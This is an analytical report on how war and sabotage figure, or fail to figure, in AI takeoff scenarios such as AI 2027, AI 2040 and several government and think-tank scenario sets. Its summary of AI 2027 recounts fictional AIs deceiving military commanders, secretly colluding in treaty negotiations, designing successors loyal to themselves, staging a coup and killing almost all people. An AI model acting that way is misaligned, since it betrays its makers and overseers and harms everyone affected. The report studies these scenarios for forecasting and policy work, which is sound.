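# Why war and interstate violence are often missing from AI takeoff scenarios

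## What an AI takeoff scenario is and how war could change one

An artificial intelligence (AI) takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A takeoff scenario is a dated or staged account of how that period might unfold. Research groups, governments and individual writers have published many, usually covering chips, the use of AI in AI research, and the rivalry between the United States and China in detail. War gets much less attention, and where it appears, it seldom changes how fast AI improves or who controls it.

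Two levels of AI ability mark out the period: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people at nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence, which is far better than the best people at nearly all of it. Writers disagree about when takeoff starts. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured it in calendar time from a system of roughly human level to a strongly superintelligent one. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy published a definition that starts earlier, once AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value), and ends at 100%. A war before either starting point would matter too, because it could change when takeoff begins. Estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of ability are called AI timelines.

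People write takeoff scenarios for three purposes. A forecast describes what its writers expect. *AI 2027*, for example, is a dated story from 2025 in which superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027. A recommendation describes what its writers think should happen. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments hold back superintelligence until 2040. A planning exercise describes several futures so that officials can test their policies against each. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office, GO-Science, describes five.

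No scenario can cover every uncertainty. In one academic attempt to list them, Kilian and colleagues chose 14 parameters with 47 possible values between them, which gave more than 15 million combinations, according to Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group. A scenario writer has to choose one sequence of events, as the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* concedes, and cannot easily stop the story to say that something happens "with 38% probability". Leaving out war is therefore a mistake only if war is likely enough, and its effects large enough, to change the dates in a forecast or the advice in a plan.

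### The inputs to AI progress

Scenario authors base their dates on assumptions about a few inputs. They most closely follow compute, the computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that companies use to train and run AI. *AI in 2030*, a projection by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the compute used to train the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If that continues, training the largest models of 2030 will take about 1,000 times as much compute as training those of 2025.

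Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, which is roughly how Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress. Finding those algorithms takes researchers, and both researchers and chips take money. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The chips also need electricity. On current trends, a single training run could draw about 10 gigawatts by 2030, more than all but the largest power plants generate.

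Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so losing compute also slows algorithmic progress. Once AI takes over much of the research, which is the central event in AI 2027 and many other scenarios, chips begin to replace researchers. A war that scattered a laboratory's staff would then probably slow its progress less than one that took its chips, though a few years earlier losing the staff might have done more harm.

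Epoch AI listed the reasons it found most credible for a break in these trends: changes in how society coordinates AI development, such as a shift in investors' mood or tight regulation; shortages of chips or energy; and changes in how companies produce AI, such as automated research. War is not on the list, though it could cause either of the first two.

### How war acts on the inputs

War can reduce the supply of compute by destroying chips in data centres or by stopping factories from making more. Russia and Ukraine both treated data centres as strategic targets from the first day of their war, according to the Middle East Institute's *The impact of the Iran war on the Gulf's grand AI plans*. But a halt in production could do more damage than most bombing campaigns, because so much of the world's AI computing power comes from recently made chips. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that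 the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If growth is steady at that rate, the total stock of computing power also multiplies by 2.5 each year, and chips from the latest twelve months make up 1 − 1/2.5, or 60%, of it. If production stopped for a year and every installed chip survived, the world would end the year with 40% of the computing power it would otherwise have had. An attacker bombing data centres would have to destroy 60% of the world's AI computing power to have the same effect.

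War can stop a chip factory without hitting it, because the loss of one input can halt output far downstream. Chipmaking can involve more than 1,000 process steps and, for some circuits, as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). A partial test came after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, when shipping mostly stopped through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. About a third of the world's helium, which chipmakers use to cool silicon wafers, comes from the region. In Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom* (2026), David Pan of the ratings agency Moody's warned that AI's chips depend on Qatari helium, Israeli bromine and gas tankers whose only exit is 21 miles wide.

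Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), written six weeks into the war, took a calmer view. AI chips earn so much that their makers can probably outbid other buyers of helium. They can probably afford higher electricity prices too. Gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen by about 70%, and Taiwan, where most AI chips come from, gets 30–40% of its power from gas. But the island's dominant chipmaker, TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), spent only about $3 billion on electricity in 2024, under 3% of its revenue. Power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten its factories. Planned data centres are more sensitive, since a 10–20% increase in total costs could lead companies to cancel some of them.

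Pan and Epoch AI can both be right, because they are considering different kinds of shortage. If a shortage raises prices but leaves goods for sale, AI companies and their suppliers can outbid almost anyone else, and other industries go without. They cannot do this if a blockade or bombardment leaves nothing to buy.

War could raise or lower spending on AI. Gulf states had reportedly put some $300 billion into AI, and a long closure of Hormuz would reduce the oil income behind it. Epoch AI put the yearly flow at tens of billions of dollars, but total capital spending on AI may soon pass $1 trillion a year. A government at war may also tax and borrow to buy weapons, leaving less money for data centres, or it may buy AI itself. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, judge that smaller wars are likely to speed up competition in military AI by demonstrating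 what works on the battlefield and spreading it. *The Closing Window* (2026) similarly argues that a war between the United States and China could increase the pressure on both to develop more advanced AI. How much this would speed a takeoff depends on what the state buys. Drones that can recognise a tank, for example, may do little to bring AGI closer, and building them uses engineers and chips that could otherwise go to general-purpose models.

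War's effects on people and ideas are harder to quantify. A state at war can draft its researchers, move them onto weapons work, lose them to emigration or shut out colleagues from hostile countries. It can also gather specialists from rival companies into one project, which might make them more productive. Secrecy mainly affects algorithms, because if governments classify results, each laboratory has to rediscover what others already know. The leader may gain from this even while the field slows down, since rivals can no longer copy its methods. The evidence for such effects comes mostly from earlier wars and other technologies.

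### Why chips are the exposed point

AI chip production depends on very few companies. Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's for much of the rest, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*. All three companies rely on others to manufacture their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that an AI chip combines a logic die, which does the calculating, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed it data. TSMC makes the logic dies and does the advanced packaging that joins them to the memory. Three companies make the memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and the American firm Micron. TSMC does most of its share of this work in Taiwan, which China claims as its own and which gets about a third of its fuel from the Middle East, as The Star's *How the Iran war could split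 the AI boom in two* (2026) notes.

AI companies could absorb the loss of some components more easily than others. In 2024 and 2025 Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers, so if a war destroyed part of that capacity, AI companies could bid against other buyers, such as makers of phones, PCs and networking equipment, for what was left. That option is narrowing as AI's share of the most advanced production rises. There is little spare supply to bid for in packaging, where the same four firms take 80–85% of TSMC's output, or in high-bandwidth memory, where they consumed nearly the entire supply in the second half of 2025. Replacing lost capacity is slow even in peacetime: Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts a major upgrade to an existing fab at about two years. Data centres take one to three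 years to build, but companies can put them in many countries, and a strike on one leaves the others running.

### War for other reasons and war over AI

Some wars that affect AI start for other reasons. The Iran war did, and so would a Chinese attempt to take Taiwan out of nationalism or a sense that time was running out. In a war over AI, one state attacks because of a rival's progress in AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain why that might happen. If a rival seems about to gain a decisive advantage, attacking now can look better than waiting. AI capabilities are also harder to count than planes or missiles, so the two sides may judge the balance of power differently and both expect to win. They add that some analysts doubt AI would give a state such an advantage. The political scientist James Fearon argues that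 countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, and others expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. But a state that wrongly feared a first strike could still be quick to attack in a crisis.

Forecasters need to treat the two kinds of war differently. An analyst can estimate the chance of a war that starts for reasons unrelated to AI without knowing anything about AI, and that risk builds up over time. If the chance in any one year is p, the chance of at least one such war in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At an illustrative 3% a year, the chance is 14% over five years and 37% over fifteen. A scenario author can take an estimate like this from outside the scenario and add it as a branch or a caveat. Wars in general are common. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since the series began in 1946, though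 few of those came anywhere near the chip supply.

A war over AI has no such outside estimate, because its likelihood depends on events within the scenario, such as who leads, by how much, and whether the other side knows. It would tend to come late, when a decisive advantage looks close. Its first targets would probably be data centres and fabs, which an invader with territorial aims might prefer to keep. Some wars would have mixed causes. For example, a government that already wants a territory may attack sooner because it is losing the AI race. The scenario's author then has to judge whether the war would have happened anyway.

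### A four-grade scale for conflict in scenarios

Scenarios differ in how strongly conflict affects events, and four grades are enough to compare them. Conflict here means war, sabotage (covert or deniable damage to a rival's programme, short of open war) or blockade (force, or the threat of it, to stop goods from entering or leaving a territory). Stealing a rival's model is espionage and does not count. The examples in the table all vary one invented story, in which an American company automates its research in 2030 and reaches superintelligence in 2032, a year ahead of a Chinese competitor.

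| Grade | Test | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nobody fights, and nobody seriously threatens to | The companies compete for staff and customers while their governments argue about tariffs |
| Threat or backdrop | People fear, threaten or prepare for conflict, or one goes on in the background, but no use of force changes the course of AI | China holds naval exercises around Taiwan in 2031; the chips keep arriving and the dates hold |
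| Outcome | Progress in AI leads to a conflict, which comes too late to affect that progress | China attacks American satellites in 2033 out of fear of a superintelligence that already exists, and the American lead survives |
| Driver | A conflict takes place and changes the speed, the leader or the outcome of AI development | A blockade of Taiwan in 2030 cuts off new chips; superintelligence slips to 2036 and the Chinese company gets there first |

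A scenario with several conflicts gets the highest grade given to any of them. The quickest way to recognise a driver is to check whether the dates, the leader or the ending would have to change if the conflict were removed from the story.

Scenarios in which a threat of war succeeds are hard to classify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a short fictional story in which an American company builds AI that can do almost all remote work. China, fearing that superintelligence is next, threatens a hot war, and the United States accepts an agreement that lets China verify that American development is moving slowly. The threat changes the course of AI, but this report still classes the story as a threat, with a note of its effect, because nobody in it uses force to destroy chips or turn back ships. The author therefore never has to work out what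 a war would do to the inputs to AI development.

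## War and sabotage in AI 2027 and AI 2040

Threats of war recur throughout *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known takeoff scenario. Officials in Washington and Beijing discuss a blockade, an invasion and strikes on data centres, but neither country's armed forces ever attack the other's. Millions of people have read the scenario, including the American vice president, J. D. Vance, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), an interview with lead author Daniel Kokotajlo. In July 2026 his group, the AI Futures Project, followed it with *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes a way to avoid the race that *AI 2027* describes.

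AI 2027 was written by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and was restarted many times until the story seemed plausible. It has one beginning and two endings, which split in October 2027.

### AI 2027 before the split

In AI 2027, the race is led by two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. OpenBrain uses each model (Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on) to speed up research on the next. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind, and China has only about 12% of the world's AI compute. The Chinese government begins to merge the country's AI companies into one project and sends most new chips to a single site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Some Party members go further and suggest blockading or invading Taiwan to take away the West's advantage in chips. AI 2027 addresses this idea only in two short questions, then has China turn to theft.

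In AI 2027, Chinese spies and hackers steal Agent-2 in February 2027, copying it in fragments from 25 servers in under two hours. This report doesn't grade the theft because it is espionage, but it changes the race more than any act of force before the scenario splits into two endings. DeepCent can now automate part of its own research, and by August it is only two months behind OpenBrain. The American president responds to the theft with cyberattacks on DeepCent. They do no serious immediate damage because China has put 40% of its AI compute at Tianwan and disconnected the site from outside networks. Both countries then move forces around Taiwan, but no conflict follows.

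By this time AI is second on the White House's list of priorities. In a footnote, the scenario gives first place to whatever crisis is happening and offers three guesses: an arms build-up around Taiwan, a new war in the Middle East, or political upheaval at home. It never chooses one, and its plot would be the same with any of them. In reality the type of crisis might matter a lot, since a build-up around Taiwan would threaten the supply of AI chips and most domestic upheavals would not. The Iran war, which fits the second guess, began a year before the footnote's date.

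In August 2027 the White House realises how fast AI research has become. OpenBrain's models speed up its progress 25-fold, while DeepCent's speed up its progress tenfold. Officials ask the Pentagon to plan physical attacks on Chinese data centres as a last resort if America's lead comes under threat. Hawks in Beijing again urge action against Taiwan, where TSMC still makes more than 80% of America's AI chips. Chinese leaders also see the appeal of an arms control treaty, but American diplomats show no interest.

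OpenBrain then finds signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against it, and a joint committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using it. Those in favour of continuing argue that a slowdown would give up America's lead, unless the government could sabotage the Chinese project, probably with physical strikes, or negotiate a treaty at the last minute. Both options seem extreme and unlikely. But if a strike on Tianwan could set China back by a year, the committee could stop using Agent-4 and keep America's lead, and the dilemma behind both endings would mostly disappear. Tianwan would be a tempting target because it holds 60% of China's AI compute in August, and disconnecting a site from the internet does not protect it from missiles. However, an attack beside the world's largest nuclear power plant could release radiation, which might deter even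 a president who was willing to risk war.

### The race ending

In one ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. By November DeepCent is three months behind, and China offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. The president refuses because America is winning. Meanwhile, Agent-4 has designed its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests rather than its makers'.

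In 2028, Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, including the means for an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. China's AI makes the same argument about the United States in Beijing. Fear of war leads both militaries to speed up their use of AI and both governments to open special economic zones, where AI directs the building of factories, robots and weapons. AI 2027 lists possible weapons including undersea drones that follow nuclear submarines and small attack drones that spies could smuggle in and launch at data centres.

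The two sides end the build-up in 2029 by agreeing to replace their AIs with a single, jointly designed successor. The real bargain is between the two AIs, which do not want to fight each other, and the successor serves them both. In mid-2030 the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, trains a less capable model that researchers can monitor, and loses its lead. The president makes up for this by merging the leading American projects, which gives OpenBrain half the world's AI compute, five times DeepCent's share.

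The two countries also launch cyberattacks on each other's AI projects. The attacks, and China's precautions against them, slow DeepCent by about 25% in December 2027 and by 40% in February 2028. OpenBrain also slows down, but by less.

AI 2027 leaves unclear whether the sabotage also decides who leads. In February, OpenBrain's AI multiplies the speed of its research by 200 and DeepCent's by 150, but the scenario does not specify whether the 150 already includes the 40% loss from the attacks. If it does, DeepCent would have reached 250 without the attacks (150 ÷ 0.6) and might have led. If it does not, DeepCent's actual multiplier is 90, and it would still have trailed, at 150, without the attacks. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute OpenBrain's lead to its advantage in compute, so they probably think the sabotage widens a lead that OpenBrain would have had anyway.

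AI 2027 comes closest to open war in December 2027. China fears that America's lead will become insurmountable, wants a mutual slowdown, and considers going to war if it cannot get one. It was already preparing to invade Taiwan. AI 2027 also refers readers to the case for MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction), a proposed form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Diplomats discuss war, a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator, but none of these happens. AI 2027 says there is no agreement because neither government wants to be seen giving in and neither trusts the technology for checking on the other. These reasons do not explain why China, with an invasion already in preparation, also decides against war.

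Two months later OpenBrain's AI warns the president that racing hard could provoke China into war, possibly nuclear war. He races anyway, hoping that China will not fight and that, if it does, the two sides can probably make a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons. China makes vague threats but does not attack, and in July 2028 the two countries sign a treaty. Their AIs have again negotiated it and included a private bargain. By October people are watching films about the war that never happened. In about 2030 the AIs, which have been planning a bloodless coup for years, help protesters overthrow the Chinese Communist Party.

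### The grades for AI 2027

| When | Event | Grade | Effect on the plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | Chinese officials discuss a blockade or invasion of Taiwan | Threat or backdrop | None; China steals a model instead |
| February 2027 | A crisis of some kind, perhaps a war, occupies the White House | Threat or backdrop | None |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 | Not counted (espionage) | Keeps China in the race |
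| February 2027 | American cyberattacks on DeepCent | Threat or backdrop | None, since they do little damage |
| February 2027 | Both countries move forces around Taiwan | Threat or backdrop | None |
| August 2027 | The Pentagon plans strikes on data centres; Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan | Threat or backdrop | None |
| 2028–2029, race ending | Arms build-up | Threat or backdrop | Gives AIs weapons, factories and the trust of both militaries |
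| Mid-2030, race ending | AI kills almost everyone | Outcome | Ends human control for good, long after superintelligence |
| From December 2027, slowdown ending | Cyberattacks by both countries | Driver | Slow DeepCent by 25%, then 40% |
| December 2027 to July 2028, slowdown ending | China considers and threatens war | Threat or backdrop | None; the president races regardless |
| About 2030, slowdown ending | Coup in China | Outcome | Removes a government that had already lost the race |

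Conflict therefore counts as an outcome in the race ending and a driver in the slowdown ending. But the driver is hacking, and no bombing or blockade affects a chip supply. AI 2027 gives the hacking's first measured effect, the 25%, in a footnote.

AI 2027 never shows a war, which is surprising because its own list of takeaways says that the race to superintelligence will end in war, a deal or effective surrender, and that a country facing surrender may prefer to fight. Both endings contain a deal. The slowdown ending also leads to something close to surrender, with a new Chinese government and a world government under obvious American control.

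In AI 2027, China has to hold back at least four times: in mid-2026, August 2027, December 2027 and early 2028. Peace may have been the most likely next step at each point, but if the chance of restraint were 90% each time, the chance of getting through all four without war would be only about 66%.

The date of an attack on Taiwan would also matter a great deal. Suppose that American compute doubles every year, in line with the worldwide trend in AI 2027, and that TSMC makes 80% of the new chips. If China had cut off TSMC's exports in mid-2026, then a year later, just as AI was taking over their research, American companies would have had about 60% of the compute they would otherwise have had. If China had waited until August 2027, they would still have had about 83% by December, when the race ending reaches superintelligence. China's hawks had a much stronger case the first time they made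 it, but AI 2027 gives that occasion the fewest words.

### AI 2040: a deal that both sides can destroy

AI 2040: Plan A begins in a similar world, where superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did not act. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of both scenarios, explains that the main convention is that America makes only good decisions, while every other country behaves as it would in real life. China's consent therefore has to be believable. Alexander argues that China shares America's fears about AI and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. In AI 2027, China is also losing, and this leads its officials to consider invading Taiwan.

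Under the deal, the two governments take joint control of new chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, and move those to data centres that the other side can inspect. AI then improves at an agreed pace until the mid-2030s, when it pauses at about the level of the best human experts. Alexander considers control of new chips easy, because the few companies and factories involved are in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". Taiwan is one of those places, and the plan depends on TSMC making chips there under joint inspection for years. The two governments dispute Taiwan's status, and a war over it would probably end both the deal and the chip supply.

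Plan A gives the risk that the deal will collapse as its main reason for not going more slowly. Alexander's clearest precedent is START, the series of nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, which lasted for decades until Russia suspended the last of them in 2023, a year into its invasion of Ukraine. The war was not about arms control, but it damaged an arms control agreement. Plan A would be exposed to such wars for much longer than AI 2027. At the earlier illustrative rate of 3% a year, the chance of at least one relevant war between publication and superintelligence is about 8% for AI 2027 and about a third for AI 2040. Alexander also argues, in a point left out of the main text, that the longer the world delays AI, the more the risk of nuclear war and other disasters adds up.

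Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if the deal broke down, the race could restart with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before, and would go faster as a result. He therefore wants the countries to destroy the data centres built after the deal, which would return them roughly to where they started.

Under the scenario's method, Mutually Assured Compute Destruction, each country builds its new data centres where its rival could most easily seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. According to a passage quoted by the blogger hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, American and Canadian forces would move in as soon as the deal dissolved, and China would blow up its own chips to keep them out of American hands. In Mongolia, China would move in and America would blow up its own chips. In the main story the deal holds and nobody carries this out, so it counts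 as a threat, though it helps make the build-up of compute acceptable.

The plan to destroy the chips if the deal fails is weakest when someone has to carry it out. Two nuclear powers would be seizing each other's most valuable property just after their most important agreement had failed. Each would also have a reason to delay destroying its own chips while taking the other's. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, accepts that building so many data centres makes sense only if the destruction is reliable, among other conditions. Hardlyworking1 also reports the authors' view that a world war after Plan A would be no worse than any other world war with advanced AI. That seems right only if the chips have been destroyed. If they survived, both sides would be fighting with far more AI than they would have had without the deal.

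AI 2040's plan addresses two other routes to war, unequal growth and human recklessness. If the American and Chinese economies started equal and America's grew by 150% a year while China's grew by 100%, America's would be about nine times as large after ten years, and America could crush China. The plan therefore has countries limit and monitor AI-driven growth. To prevent any leader from launching nuclear weapons on a whim, governments give AIs the final say over their use around 2040, once researchers are very confident that AIs share human values.

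Kokotajlo's favourite comparison for this cooperation comes from the Second World War. He told Rodriguez and Cox that Plan A would look more like the daily contact between American and Soviet staff than like a treaty signing, and that the two countries planned a war together even while Soviet spies were stealing atomic secrets. The comparison supports his claim that rivals can cooperate without trust, but it took a war against Germany to bring these two together.

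### Plan B and what the authors have said about war

AI 2040 puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%. Some of the remaining probability could go to other deals, but by the scenario's own reasoning a good part should go to war or effective surrender. AI 2040 covers some of these possibilities in shorter stories about other plans. SmarterX, an AI education company, describes Plan B as a US-led coalition fighting China, and Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* lists sabotage among the choices the US and China face.

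Plan B reportedly begins with cyberattacks on Chinese data centres and chip factories and escalates to physical strikes, but these reportedly delay China by only tens of percent, close to the 25–40% in AI 2027. By 2031 China is on course for superintelligence within the year, and the president has to choose between letting much more powerful AIs take over and going to war. The reported advice is to reject both and try another plan. On this account, the attacks in Plan B drive events much more than the hacking in AI 2027 does, because they determine the pace of the whole story.

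Plan B is also a sketch. When a reader asked about a gap in Plan S, a proposal for a long pause in AI development, the AI Futures Project replied that the short scenarios, including Plan B, had received less detail than the main one, "ending ambiguously rather than driving to a specific concrete outcome". This matters little for most of the plans, but Plan B stops at the decision to go to war and so leaves out which chips survive and who reaches superintelligence afterwards.

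According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo counts a third world war among the five major problems he thinks a race to superintelligence creates. His group's scenarios mostly treat that war as a possible result of the race, and seldom as something that could interrupt the race or prevent a deal. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement came close to suggesting that war could block one. He doubted that politicians would ever connect AI with China in the way Plan A requires, and pointed out that the United States regarded China as its main challenge and had just gone to war with Iran.

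## War in the scenarios of governments, think tanks and other authors

Other authors mostly treat war as the AI Futures Project does. Governments and think tanks write a good deal about wars that advanced AI might cause, but much less about wars that might delay it. Conflict does slow AI down in a few of their scenarios, but these either skip over the war or end soon after it starts.

### War as a result of AI

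In March 2025 about 30 people, including security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives, met in Ottawa to discuss what AI could mean for national security by 2030. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota 2026) describes the futures the participants considered. The scenarios differ in how fast AI improves (five possibilities), whether people can control it (two) and how many developers are at the frontier (three). Cass-Beggs and da Mota picked five of the 30 combinations.

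War is not one of the three variables. "Global conflict" appears in a long list of other influences, next to pandemics and trade crises. The paper mostly leaves these out for simplicity and invites readers to add them. War also appears as a consequence of AI. In the scenario called Hypercompetition, at least two rivals have superintelligences they can control, and the main danger is "hyperwar", a war that AI starts or helps to fight.

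A war would have fitted naturally into the slowest scenario, in which AI in 2030 is barely better than today's. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think such a stall unlikely, but accept that "a significant global cyber event or other global-scale catastrophe" could cause one. Yet they list rapid growth among the scenario's effects and recommend that governments promote the use of AI. That would be strange advice for a country just after a catastrophe, so they seem to have imagined a peaceful stall. They also deliberately favoured faster scenarios because they think governments neglect them.

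Two American think tanks also start with AI and ask how it affects states. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) describes eight futures that could follow from AGI, including one called "Cold War 2". It looks at how far a few developers or states control AGI, and at whether the result favours the United States. The table below does not grade the eight futures, because this information and a single title are not enough to judge them. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), covers how AGI affects competition between the United States and China, which it describes as a relatively neglected subject. How a conflict between the two countries would affect AGI is a separate question.

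War gets more weight in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to end in human extinction if development continues as it is. The team describes four ways in which governments might respond to advanced AI, partly based on other people's proposals, and uses them to organise about 400 research questions. It also rates each response for the risk of war:

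- **Off Switch and Halt (low):** countries build the means to stop AI development and eventually use them.
- **Light-Touch (medium):** companies carry on much as they do now.
- **US National Project (high):** the American government races for control of AI worldwide.
- **Threat of Sabotage (high):** countries hold back each other's AI projects by threatening to attack them.

The MIRI team counts only "AI-related conflict between great powers" as war. The low rating for a halt makes sense on that definition, because a halt would remove much of the reason for such a conflict. But the team also thinks researchers might need decades before development could safely resume, so wars for other reasons could threaten a halt for even longer than they would threaten Plan A. At the earlier illustrative rate of 3% a year, the chance of at least one war in 20 years is about 46%.

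### Conflict that slows AI

Threat of Sabotage, which closely resembles MAIM, is the only one of the MIRI team's scenarios in which conflict sets the pace of AI development. Countries might attack, but the team thinks threats alone could keep progress slow. It lists slower development among the scenario's advantages and escalation among its drawbacks. In both this scenario and MAIM, conflict counts as a threat if nobody attacks and as a driver if somebody does.

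For the first version of the British government's scenarios, in 2023, GO-Science worked with more than 70 experts. It chose five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. It then removed the incoherent ones, and the experts voted on a shortlist of 13 to choose the final five scenarios. The June 2026 update has new narratives and six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5. War comes under "Global cooperation", which includes the question "will AI competition and militarisation exacerbate conflict?" As in the Canadian workshop, the question is about AI's effect on war. GO-Science takes the same view in its notes on how the uncertainties interact. It pairs low cooperation with more capable AI, because powerful systems could set off an arms race, and does not mention that a conflict could cut off the supply of chips.

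However, conflict does change AI progress in one of the five narratives, Open Frontier, where progress slows after 2028 because "geopolitical conflict disrupted supply chains" and left developers short of compute. A later passage places the conflict in East Asia and adds export controls as a second cause. By 2030 AI speeds up AI research but cannot fully automate it. Because of the shortage, businesses turn to cheaper models that need less computing power, and China becomes the leading AI supplier outside the United States and Europe.

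GO-Science does not say who fought, for how long, or whether Taiwan's fabs survived. If China fought, its success as a supplier to most of the world needs explaining, since sanctions, a blockade or damage to its own chipmakers could have prevented it.

Readers can also easily miss the conflict in Open Frontier. Another scenario, Slow Burn, has the same capability score but no war. In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because of limited compute, the limits of current designs and a shortage of good data. An annex that officials can use on its own gives only these causes for the slowdown in both scenarios. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the set for its own planning, it kept the three scenarios with the most capable AI and dropped Open Frontier, so its version has no scenario in which conflict holds AI back.

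In Take-Off, the most extreme of the five scenarios, the AI race is as tense as the Cold War, but no use of force changes AI progress by 2030. Only the outlook to 2040 includes a warning that disruption in important regions could slow progress and narrow the leaders' advantage. GO-Science also advises officials to test their plans against shocks, and its example of an unexpected event is worldwide support for safety standards. Its evidence on supply chains describes the Gulf states as rising AI hubs with cheap energy and plenty of capital, but omits the war with Iran, which had begun more than three months before publication.

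Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) follow a conflict much more closely in *Advanced AI*. They wrote five scenarios, each with two endings, for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. Like GO-Science, they consulted experts and combined a set of variables. According to the think tank's *The future of AI*, they chose the scenarios to be varied and thought-provoking as well as plausible, so a war in one of the five does not imply a 20% chance of war.

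In Arms Race, American intelligence finds evidence that China is preparing to invade Taiwan in 2029. In February 2028, an American cyberattack cuts off much of the power to China's main AI project and sets it back by a month. DeepCent would lose about as much time in AI 2027 if it ran 25% below its normal speed for four months. China attacks power grids near American data centres, but backup generators limit the damage. By July, projections suggest that the United States could have superhuman AI before 2029. China proposes that both countries pause military AI, and links the offer to what it does next in the Taiwan Strait. Washington refuses because it could not check whether China was complying. China acts a month later, months earlier than the intelligence had indicated, so the war is partly about AI as well as territory.

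In the Hot War ending, Chinese troops land on Taiwan, and the plants of the island's leading chipmaker burn. China hits several American data centres to disrupt the AI that American forces rely on. The United States strikes Chinese data centres and warns that it will treat any further attack on American ones as a nuclear first strike. The story ends there, in mid-2028. Both sides have lost data centres, and factories that could have replaced the chips are gone, but Özcan and colleagues give no new date for superhuman AI and do not say who reaches it.

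In the other ending, Multipolar World, China blockades Taiwan. The United States issues a 72-hour ultimatum, China replies with a nuclear threat, and Washington offers concessions. Both countries pause some military AI programmes and let outside auditors into data centres and chip factories. The auditors have trouble telling forbidden training from ordinary commercial use, so governments restrict commercial AI as well. The blockade therefore slows AI through a political bargain, separately from any effect on chip deliveries, and an analyst who treated war only as a loss of compute would miss this.

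### An invasion that delays AGI

*An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, an April 2025 reply to AI 2027, is the clearest exception to the general pattern. It accepts most of AI 2027's technical assumptions but changes the politics, and it presents the result as semi-plausible, not as the most likely future. In the scenario, a trade war causes a depression and cuts America off from most Taiwanese chips. China invades Taiwan in late 2026, a year or two earlier than it had planned. The United States stays out, partly because it now imports so little from the island. TSMC's engineers destroy their factory to prevent China from capturing it.

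Both countries then rush to build the world's largest fab, but even optimists expect that to take more than four years. The American president also limits the share of chips that OpenBrain can use, to leave some for other purposes. China steals American models and builds a system slightly better than its best human researcher. China had hoped that copies of the system would equal thousands of extra researchers, but the copies think too much alike, and research goes only three times as fast. By the end of 2027 progress is very slow. The author hopes that safety campaigners can use the time to win a treaty that limits new fabs until researchers know how to make AI safe.

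The stall follows from the story's assumptions. Training compute for the largest models has been growing at least fourfold a year, so after four years without growth, developers would have 1/256 of the compute they could have expected (4⁴ = 256). In the story, efficiency gains halve the cost of compute in 2027, but four years at that rate would equal only a 16-fold increase. Those gains would probably have come without the war too, so they would not close the gap.

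The political assumptions are weaker. In the story, the US government can ignore the invasion because American companies already manage without new Taiwanese chips. In reality their dependence has grown, so a president would have much more reason to intervene. By early December 2026 China had not invaded.

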